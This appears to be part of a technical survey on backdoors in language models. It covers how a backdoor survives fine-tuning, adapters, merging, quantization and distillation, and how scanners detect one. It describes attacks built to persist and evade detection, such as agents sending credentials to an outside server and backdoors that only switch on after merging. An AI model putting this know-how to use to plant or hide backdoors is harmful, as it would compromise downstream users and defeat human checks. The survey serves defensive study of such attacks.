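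The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against widespread attacks than against targeted ones. Suppose each time a backdoor is triggered, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody traces the result to the model's weights. (The figure is invented, and the real one could be much lower.) The chance that the backdoor remains undiscovered after n uses is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 99% after ten uses and less than 1% after 5,000. A backdoor that had harmed large numbers of people would probably have been discovered, so attacks on that scale are likely to be rare or nonexistent. A backdoor aimed at a single company might be triggered only a few times, so the lack of known cases is very weak evidence against that kind of attack.

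## Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, merging and compression

Researchers test whether a backdoor survives by planting one in a model, fine-tuning, merging or compressing that model, and comparing the attack success rate before and after. This rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the behavior the attacker wanted.

An attack success rate can overstate or understate the threat. A clean classifier sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake, so a rate of 10% can mean that nothing is left of the backdoor. But if the attacker wants an agent to run a command that a clean model would never run, even a low rate is dangerous. At 8% per attempt, an attacker with 20 independent attempts has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

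### Fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020) that a backdoor in a language model could survive fine-tuning. In their text classifiers, a keyword could still control the answer after the user had trained the model further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained chat models to write insecure code in response to a cue, then gave them the kind of safety training that companies use. The backdoor stayed active, and in one configuration the rate of insecure code rose slightly, though that may have been noise.

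People who download a model usually fine-tune it for a task of their own, and experiments have found that this removes much of a simple backdoor. These experiments are more recent than *Sleeper Agents*, which people often cite as evidence that further training doesn't remove backdoors.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three small Qwen and Llama models. Most of the backdoors made the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned each model twice on clean data. The first round used film reviews that the model had to judge as positive or not, the same task they had used to plant the backdoor. The second round used programming and mathematics, with some of the film reviews mixed back in.

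| Model and backdoor | At release | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, simple | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, simple | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

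The simple backdoor nearly vanished from these two models, though in the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it still worked 70% of the time after the first round. The backdoor made by editing weights worked only about half the time but hardly faded. The backdoor designed to persist was unaffected when the second round included film reviews, but its success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67% when Cui and colleagues left them out. Developers mix in old examples like these to stop a model forgetting what it has learned, and apparently this can preserve a backdoor too.

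Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, used larger models and two different kinds of training. Their models were agents that fix software bugs, with a backdoor that made them send a credentials file to an outside server. The backdoor worked every time at first. After 3,000 rounds of training on clean examples, it worked 8% of the time in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model.

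The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which the agent is rewarded for solving tasks. Afterwards, the three rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 triggered cases per model, so a change of one point is a single case. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but that could also be chance. Reinforcement learning was unlikely to remove the backdoor, because the rewards depended on fixing bugs and the tasks didn't include the trigger.

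Zhan and colleagues also made a version of the backdoor designed to persist. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. On the largest model, the figures were 37% and 36%. However, planting the original backdoor had cut the number of benchmark tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop that a developer would have noticed by comparing it with the clean version.

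Damage like that does not always occur. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so its accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor.

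Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests is a more direct repair, but Li and colleagues got very uneven results from it. They trained each of five models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests on 50 examples of refusals. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an increase of only three of the 50 test prompts. The base version of that Llama model ended up complying with every harmful request, with or without the trigger.

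Clean examples lack the trigger, so fine-tuning on them weakens a backdoor only incidentally, by changing weights that the backdoor also depends on. How much survives depends on which weights change, by how much, and how thoroughly the model had learned the backdoor. In one set of comparisons by Zhan and colleagues, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%.

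Fine-tuning will probably remove less of a backdoor if the developer trains only briefly or freezes most of the network, as Gu and colleagues did with their traffic-sign model. Fine-tuning for a new task may weaken a backdoor, but this is best treated as luck.

### Adapters

An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so one would expect a backdoor in the base to keep working. Li and colleagues found this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They trained two types of adapter on two backdoored versions of the model, using clean data for two tasks. The backdoor worked at least 99.7% of the time in all eight combinations. A defence applied during training reduced the success rate to between 4% and 79% in seven combinations and made no difference in the eighth.

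The backdoor can also be in the adapter. Users sometimes combine several adapters, and Li and colleagues tested whether a backdoor still works after this. They took an adapter with a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests and merged it, without further training, with a clean adapter for common-sense questions.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 98% to 99% of 99 harmful requests before the merge and only 9% to 10% afterwards. Its accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions changed by about a percentage point at most, so someone who checked only the intended skill would have seen nothing wrong. Li and colleagues then tried a method for restoring safety to the adapter before the merge, but it reduced the attack's success by at most four points across the models they tested.

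The reported success rate is even higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 95% to 96%, but that number is nearly meaningless. It counts every request the model doesn't refuse, and the model refused only 0% to 2% of requests without the backdoored adapter. With the adapter, it refused slightly more, 4% to 5%.

The Qwen result is evidence that a bad adapter, combined with a clean one, can undo a model's safety training. It is weaker evidence about backdoors because the published results don't include the combined model's refusal rate without the trigger, so some of the change may be a general drop in refusals rather than an effect of the trigger. The attack also used an adapter made to be combined with others, so a backdoor introduced into an adapter through poisoned data might survive less well.

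### Why merging can dilute a backdoor

In the merging formula, λ scales everything that fine-tuning changed in a parent. Suppose a fine-tune F differs from its base B by C + V, where C is the useful changes and V is the backdoor. A merge that includes F with weight λ then contains λC + λV. If ten fine-tunes contribute equally, λ is 0.1 and the merge contains a tenth of V.

The behaviour needn't shrink by the same proportion, because a model picks its answer by comparing scores. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The normal one leads by 3 points, V adds 8 points to the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and λ scales that effect in proportion. The probability of the attacker's answer is then

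p = 1 / (1 + e^−(8λ − 3))

Suppose a model with the backdoor's full weight change gives the attacker's answer 99% of the time. With half of that change, the rate is 73%. It falls to 27% with a quarter and 10% with a tenth, compared with 5% for a model with none of the change. These invented numbers show how a backdoor can survive a merge of two models but nearly disappear in a merge of ten.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image classifiers (*Backdoor Vectors*, 2025). To isolate the backdoor, they subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored one, then added the difference to a clean model in increasing amounts. The attack success rate climbed steeply, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

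Merging doesn't dilute a backdoor in the base, because the formula starts from the whole of B and scales only the differences from it. The backdoor enters the merge intact, apart from whatever the fine-tunes removed. Dilution also doesn't help much when several parents have the same backdoor, for instance because their developers all trained on one poisoned dataset. If five of six equally weighted parents each contribute a sixth of a similar V, the merge has about five sixths of it.

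### Merging as a defence

In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a way to clean up backdoored models. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews, planted a different backdoor in each of five copies, and averaged the copies in various combinations.

| Type of trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Average of all five and a clean model | Clean model alone |
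|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one answer | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column gives the rate at which a clean model makes the same mistakes, so only the excess over that rate is due to the backdoor. At half strength, every backdoor still worked well. At one-sixth strength, most backdoored models had error rates within a few points of the clean model's. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% throughout.

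The better result came from a merge in which five of the six parents had backdoors. The publisher of such a merge wouldn't need to know which parents were backdoored. But the defence worked because each backdoor was in only one parent, and someone picking models from a hub can't easily confirm that.

The result varied with the task. With news articles, attack success averaged 2.8% for the six-way merge, against 2.1% for a clean model. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, it averaged 26.5% against 15.4%, so a good deal of the backdoors' effect remained. Arora and colleagues report that merging also worked with Llama 2 and Mistral models, and put the average reduction in attack success at about 75%.

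### Backdoors designed to survive a merge

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) also found, in *BadMerging*, that merging defeats ordinary backdoors. In their tests with image classifiers, existing attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging. They attribute this to the scaling applied during merging, and report success rates above 90% for a backdoor they designed to withstand it.

Their attack can also affect tasks that the attacker's model was never trained for. For example, the attacker might contribute a model that recognises everyday objects, which is then merged with someone else's model that recognises traffic signs. A trigger can then make the merged model mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign. Checking the traffic-sign model wouldn't help, because the backdoor came from the other model.

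*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a merged language model inherits the backdoor from a single malicious parent and still performs well on its ordinary tasks. In the paper's experiments, this held for several models and merging methods, and for merges that included real-world models.

How well these attacks work depends heavily on the merge. Pawlak and colleagues combined one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task, each with a weight of 0.1. An ordinary backdoor worked on less than 0.3% of images. The one from *BadMerging* worked on 27% with one dataset and 84% with another, with large differences between runs. Pawlak and colleagues' strengthened version reached 97% and almost 100%. Diluting a purpose-built backdoor tenfold therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

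Some backdoors that appear to survive merging were not inherited from a backdoored parent. Pawlak and colleagues found that the triggers from *BadMerging* exploit weaknesses in the original base model and still work on merges made only from clean models. This helps explain why dilution does so little against them. It also means that a perfect record of a merge's parents wouldn't reveal the problem, since every parent could be exactly what its publisher said it was.

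Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, found that merging can even make such a trigger more effective. They merged image classifiers for six tasks. The attacker controlled the model for one task and targeted another. On the targeted task's images, the trigger worked 79% of the time against that task's own model and 98% of the time after the merge. The attacker hadn't supplied that model, so the 79% probably reflects the same weakness in the base model.

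Both groups also tried to repair merged models. Pawlak and colleagues subtracted the weight changes of a backdoor they had made themselves, because they thought different backdoors would resemble one another. This reduced the success rate of the *BadMerging* attack from 84% to about 65% on one dataset but barely affected their own stronger attack. In Zhu and colleagues' test of the same repair, the attack still succeeded 64% of the time, and average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 42.9%.

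Zhu and colleagues' method trains an extra model to counteract backdoors and adds it to the merge. It cut the attack's success rate on the targeted task to 0.5% and lowered average accuracy by about five points. On one of the six tasks, accuracy fell from 62% to 46%, which might be too much for someone who wanted the merged model for that task. The method hasn't been tested in the same way on large language models, and Pawlak and colleagues also caution that their results come from image models.

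### Repeated merging

Many merged models on the hub were made from other merges, so the same parent can enter more than once. If model M is half model F and someone merges M equally with F, the result contains 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or three quarters, of F's changes. A backdoor in F that was diluted in the first merge could regain much of its strength in the second.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting where adapters are averaged frequently. Sixteen participants each trained an adapter on their own data, exchanged adapters with their neighbours, averaged what they received, and repeated the process. One participant was an attacker whose adapter had a backdoor that made the model refuse requests containing the trigger.

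The other adapters never trained on a poisoned example, but with Llama 2, the worst-affected of them refused up to 78% of triggered requests by the end, compared with 5% when there was no attacker. For the first twelve rounds the refusal rate barely differed from the rate without an attacker, so an early check would have found almost nothing. The rate then climbed sharply, possibly because the backdoor had to reach a certain strength before it affected the model's answers.

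The participants could largely prevent this by testing one another's adapters before averaging them, which reduced the average rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to 2.2% or less. The backdoor should spread more slowly on a hub, where the attacker wouldn't send a fresh copy every round. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that every merge dilutes a backdoor further.

### Quantization

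An ordinary backdoor will probably survive quantization. Quantization changes the weights only slightly and usually preserves most of a model's abilities, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor should be more fragile than those abilities. This is an inference from how quantization works, and very coarse rounding could damage both the backdoor and the abilities.

Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite problem, a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). It is possible because models that behave differently at full precision can round to the same quantized weights. With steps of 0.04, for example, 1.03 and 1.05 both become 1.04.

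*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test on a Llama-3.1-8B model altered so that its backdoor would stay inactive until someone merged the model. At full precision, the attack never succeeded, with or without the trigger. Light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised the success rate only to 0.83%. Quantizing the model to 8 bits raised it to 91.67% with the trigger and 72.5% without.

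Most of that jump is not strictly a backdoor, because the model usually misbehaved without the trigger too. The researchers note that quantization damaged its safety more generally. The result also comes from a single, deliberately altered model, so it is weak evidence of how often models nobody has tampered with change in this way. Still, the full-precision model's clean test result didn't hold for the quantized copy, which matters on a hub where volunteers make most of the copies that people run.

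### Distillation

A student model learns only from its teacher's outputs, so a backdoor would most obviously pass to it when some of the prompts contain the trigger. The teacher then misbehaves in its answers, and the student learns to do the same. If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher's outputs should look normal and the student should not inherit the backdoor.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an exception to this in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a teacher model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that wasn't a correctly formatted number sequence. A student trained on the numbers chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In other experiments, students picked up harmful tendencies in the same way.

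The effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A model with two weights shows why data about one thing can transfer a change in another. Suppose the model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The student's weights are both 1.0, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher's to 1.2 and 1.1. For the inputs 1 and 2, the teacher gives 3.4 and the student gives 3.0.

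Training changes each of the student's weights in proportion to the gap of 0.4 and to that weight's input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go up by 0.04 and 0.08, to 1.04 and 1.08. Both move towards the teacher's weights, although the example was unrelated to why the teacher's weights changed. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this for a small training step when teacher and student start from the same weights. Without a shared starting point, a weight may have a different function in each network, so copying the teacher's outputs doesn't necessarily copy its hidden traits.

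Later findings disagree about how robust the effect is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress it. Paraphrasing didn't stop the transfer in Draganov and colleagues' experiment, but they used text written to carry a preference, which may transmit it more robustly than strings of numbers do.

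A general preference is also easier to transmit than a backdoor, because it can influence every output a little, whereas a backdoor may affect none of them until the trigger appears. The password-dependent preferences in Draganov and colleagues' work suggest that conditional behaviour can pass through training data too, but in that case somebody deliberately poisoned the data. It is still largely unknown whether an ordinary backdoor passes by accident from a teacher to a student with the same base.

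### Following a backdoor from D to Q

In the example chain, a backdoor from D has to pass through F and the merge M to reach the quantized copy Q. Suppose the merge gives F and G equal weight.

| Step | What probably happens to the backdoor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| D to F | F learns it if D has enough poisoned examples | Measured in other language models |
| F to M | It weakens but may still work often | Measured in text classifiers, inferred for a chat model |
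| M to Q | It survives if it is still strong in M | Inferred |
| D to Q as a whole | No reliable estimate | Unknown |

In the closest test to this merge, Arora and colleagues merged one backdoored parent with one clean one and measured attack success rates of 35% to 66%. Their parents had learned the same task, however, and F and G may have learned quite different ones. A method such as TIES-Merging might also drop changes that plain averaging would keep. Many of the backdoors that survived best came from researchers who controlled the whole training process. Whoever poisoned D controlled only the data, so a very durable backdoor is less likely here.

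Multiplying the survival rates of individual steps would be misleading, as experiments with several steps in a row show. For Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning cut the rate to a fifth, and subsequent reinforcement learning did not change it. A rate can also recover. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a backdoor's rate fell from 100% to 4% after the first round of fine-tuning and rose to 17% after the second, although both rounds used only clean data.

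Few studies follow a backdoor through more than one derivation, and those that do mostly repeat similar kinds of training or averaging. None of the experiments described here follows one through fine-tuning, then merging, then quantization, an ordinary history for a model on a hub. So even if M's publisher tested M and found no backdoor, the application's owner couldn't assume that Q had none.

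## Testing a model for a hidden backdoor

In the example chain, tracing Q back to the dataset D helps the application's owner only once somebody knows that D is poisoned. Every record-keeping measure has this limit, because it helps people find the descendants of a bad model but doesn't show which models are bad. Finding the bad models requires testing the data or the models themselves, and scanners for malicious files can't do that testing.

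### What each kind of test needs

A tester can search for the trigger by trying many inputs and looking for one that makes the model behave strangely. With images, software can adjust the pixels a little at a time and follow the changes that have the most effect. Text is harder to search because it consists of separate tokens, which can't be gradually adjusted. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token triggers.

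Knowing a backdoor's bad behaviour narrows the search for its trigger, but not always enough to find it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what circumstances, such as a particular year, triggered a behaviour they already knew about. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some of these probes were trained without examples of the trigger. However, a probe only evaluates the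 input the model is processing. It could raise an alarm while the application is running, but before release it finds nothing unless a test prompt triggers the backdoor.

A tester who can recognise a backdoor's trigger can't necessarily disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the change of language.

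A tester can also examine the weights without running the model. This is quick, but the tester needs to know what normal weights look like. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020, compared this approach with trigger search over several years of competitive rounds. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis worked best on small models when reference models were available, and much less well on large ones. Trigger search needed more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods developed for images often needed a lot of work before they could be used on text.

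The last approach is to compare a model with its parent or a close relative. A fine-tune always differs from its parent, so the tester has to find a difference that the stated training doesn't explain. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that both models have.

Biswas and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to protect their group of participants who exchange adapters. Each participant tested how readily a neighbour's adapter copied a refusal from an example, and compared it with their own adapter to test whether it had memorised a refusal. In the main experiment, the two tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's adapters when used alone, but none when used together. Across all the experiments, the participants rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The tests don't require knowledge of the trigger, but both check for refusals, so they might miss a backdoor that does something else.

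| Approach | Clean reference model? | Knowledge of the bad behaviour? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for triggers | Not usually | Often | Too many possible inputs |
| Reading activations | Not always | At least a general idea | The trigger has to be present |
| Examining weights | Yes, preferably several | No | Normal values differ between models |
| Comparing with a parent or relative | Yes | Depends on the test | Misses a backdoor they share |

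### Recovering triggers from language models

Reese and colleagues say large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft made the search much smaller by getting backdoored models to output some of their training data.

A chat model sometimes repeats examples from its fine-tuning data when given only the marker that opens the user's turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models repeated the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. Their scanner collects 510 outputs from a model under different sampling settings, looks for recurring strings, and tests pieces of those strings as possible triggers.

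The scanner gives each candidate x a score based on three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A measures attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, which tends to be low for a real trigger. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's output, which falls when the backdoor forces a particular answer. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The scanner averages the score over several prompts, with small penalties for empty or repetitive output, and a low total is suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed output, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

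In an invented example, an ordinary phrase with A = 0.10, H = 2.0 and D = −0.2 scores 0.02 + 1.20 − 0.04 = 1.18, while a trigger with A = 0.01, H = 0.1 and D = −0.9 scores about −0.12. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For example, it flags the model if a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions.

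Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

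Two earlier detectors did worse on the same kinds of model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models with a fixed output. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, detected 77%. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected 42%, even though the researchers had given it the exact output to look for.

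The results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made them easier to extract than a small number in a large dataset. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, all thirteen would pass about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

The scanner also needs less prior knowledge than other methods, though it needs some. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed answers and another for insecure code, and adjusted the weights in the score for each. Someone looking for an agent that leaks passwords would have to design a different final test.

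Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the company's scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs, may miss some kinds of trigger, and should be only one part of a wider defence. An attacker who knows how a detector works may also be able to train a backdoor that avoids it.

A backdoor trigger that isn't a fixed string is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested training data extraction on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. A score that compared two models ranked this output second, which is encouraging, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

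### Testing LoRA adapters

An adapter has less to inspect than a whole model, and the tester usually knows which base model it was made for. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system. A backdoor made an adapter label an attack as harmless if the text began with a citation of a particular internet standard.

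Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546 examples. The table gives the share of attacks that got past the adapter when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples added | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% (3–58% in three runs) |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% (75–98% in three runs) |
| 15 | 31% (average of three runs) | 96% (92–100% in three runs) |
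| 20 | 73% (average of three runs) | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

Twenty-five poisoned examples made up about 4% of the enlarged dataset. The 1.5-billion-parameter adapter trained on them classified 95.7% of ordinary prompts correctly, the same as the clean adapter. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples, so its size gave no protection.

Results varied a lot between runs near the point where the attack starts to work. With 22 poisoned examples, the attack's average success rate on the smaller model was 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Lelle suggests that some examples are better than others at teaching the backdoor. That may be right, but each run also had different starting weights and a different order of training data, so the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

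The same number of poisoned examples also had different effects in other set-ups. With 25 poisoned examples, the average success rate on Llama-3.2-1B was 71%, but one of the three adapters reached only about 30%. On the smaller Qwen model, halving the adapter's rank (the narrow dimension of its two correction matrices) from 16 to 8 reduced the success rate from 100% to 53%. A longer trigger made of common words worked 79% of the time.

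Lelle then tested how far the backdoors generalised beyond the exact trigger. With 50 poisoned examples, the smaller Qwen adapter let through 96% of attacks that cited other standards from the same series, but only 17% of those that cited other authorities in the same format. With the same trigger, the two Llama adapters where the backdoor worked well responded instead to the ordinary word at the start of the phrase. Attacks that began with that word, or with a longer word containing it, succeeded 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the rest. A tester therefore can't predict from the trigger alone which similar phrases will work.

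#### Probing an adapter's behaviour

Lelle's behavioural test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and measures how many the adapter labels harmless. One way to score the result is

gap = highest success rate − average success rate

In the smaller Qwen adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the best phrase worked every time and the phrases worked 30% of the time on average, so the gap was 0.70. The clean adapter's gap was 0.02. Lelle compared 30 adapters trained on poisoned data with four clean ones, and the test separated them perfectly. It still did so when the list left out the exact trigger, as long as it included other standards from the same series.

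Without such phrases, the test caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and still raised no false alarms. For the longer trigger, removing all the related phrases made the gap useless, since the clean adapter scored 0.029 and the three poisoned ones scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. The average success rate was a little more informative. It flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

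The threshold from the smaller Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on Llama, although Lelle checked only one clean adapter for each. This is promising for a hub that wants to scan many adapters. However, the tester must know that the bad outcome is labelling an attack as harmless. The bad outcome is easy to guess for a classifier with two possible answers, but not for a general chat model.

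#### Scanning an adapter's weights

Lelle's weight test doesn't require a guess about the trigger or the behaviour. An adapter for the smaller Qwen model has 196 correction matrices. For each matrix i, the test computes the typical size of its entries:

rᵢ = √(sum of the squared entries / number of entries)

The test then takes the standard deviation of these 196 values. This was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for the four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the 30 poisoned ones. The test therefore separated the two groups perfectly, and it took less than a second per adapter.

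On the larger Qwen model, the AUC fell to about 0.65. The random seed affected the weights more than the poisoned examples did. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics, and the best one caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. On Llama, the original statistic failed, but another separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones.

The thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to adapters of other ranks, it missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every adapter, clean or poisoned, at rank 32. To use this test, a hub would need clean adapters for each base model and rank, and perhaps for each kind of task. Even then, the result on the larger Qwen model suggests that the test might not work.

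In the example chain, G's publisher folded the adapter into the weights, so there is no separate file to scan. If the lineage record correctly lists B as G's base, a tester can subtract B's weights from G's to recover the combined correction, apart from rounding error. The tester would still need clean adapters to interpret the result, and the lineage record would not supply them.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

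Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. If T is any such test, then

|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

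where ε becomes negligible as the security setting, such as the length of a secret key, increases.

Their first construction works on any model but assumes that the tester can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The backdoor responds only to an input containing a valid digital signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without a secret key, so testers could try inputs for years without triggering it. This result matters most for models behind a company's online service. If the model is on a hub, the tester also has the weights and might find the part that checks the signature.

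The second construction remains undetectable even if the tester can see all the weights and training data. It applies to particular algorithms that generate random features and then learn how to combine them. The attacker tampers with the random numbers but otherwise follows the prescribed training. The proof rules out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model. However, developers don't usually train language models with these algorithms, so the proof doesn't show that an attacker could hide such a backdoor in an ordinary fine-tune of Qwen.

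*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who can only poison data are more limited. If an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs should activate a backdoor, a defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

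Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with a learnable rule, but both stayed at chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument assumes that the secret rule enters training only through the labels, and that the defender has enough labelled examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor. Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually has no such examples. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

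In the example chain, F's attacker controlled only the data, so Kaneko's result could apply to F. If F's record identifies the exact version of D, an investigator can obtain the examples that introduced the backdoor, but would still have to recognise them. An attacker who publishes their own model can also choose the random numbers and edit the weights directly, so Kaneko's result gives no such assurance about that model.

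### What a positive result means

Even a good scanner will produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are very rare. Suppose one model in 100,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one.

A scan of a million models would include 10 with backdoors, of which the scanner would flag 9.5 on average. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 clean models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

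(0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00095

So only about one flagged model in a thousand would have a backdoor. A hub that removed every flagged model would remove thousands of harmless models along with nine or ten backdoored ones.

For half of the flagged models to contain backdoors, the scanner's false-alarm rate would need to be roughly one in 105,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would have to scan over 300,000 clean models without a false alarm. Lelle's main test included four clean adapters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested thirteen clean models.

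If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, the chance that a model flagged by both has a backdoor would rise to about 8%. But both tests may well flag the same harmless model because it is unusual, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

It isn't always clear what counts as a false alarm. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted but an attacker could exploit. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass because they usually appear together in its training pictures. A scanner that finds such a shortcut has found a real fault, but not evidence of tampering.

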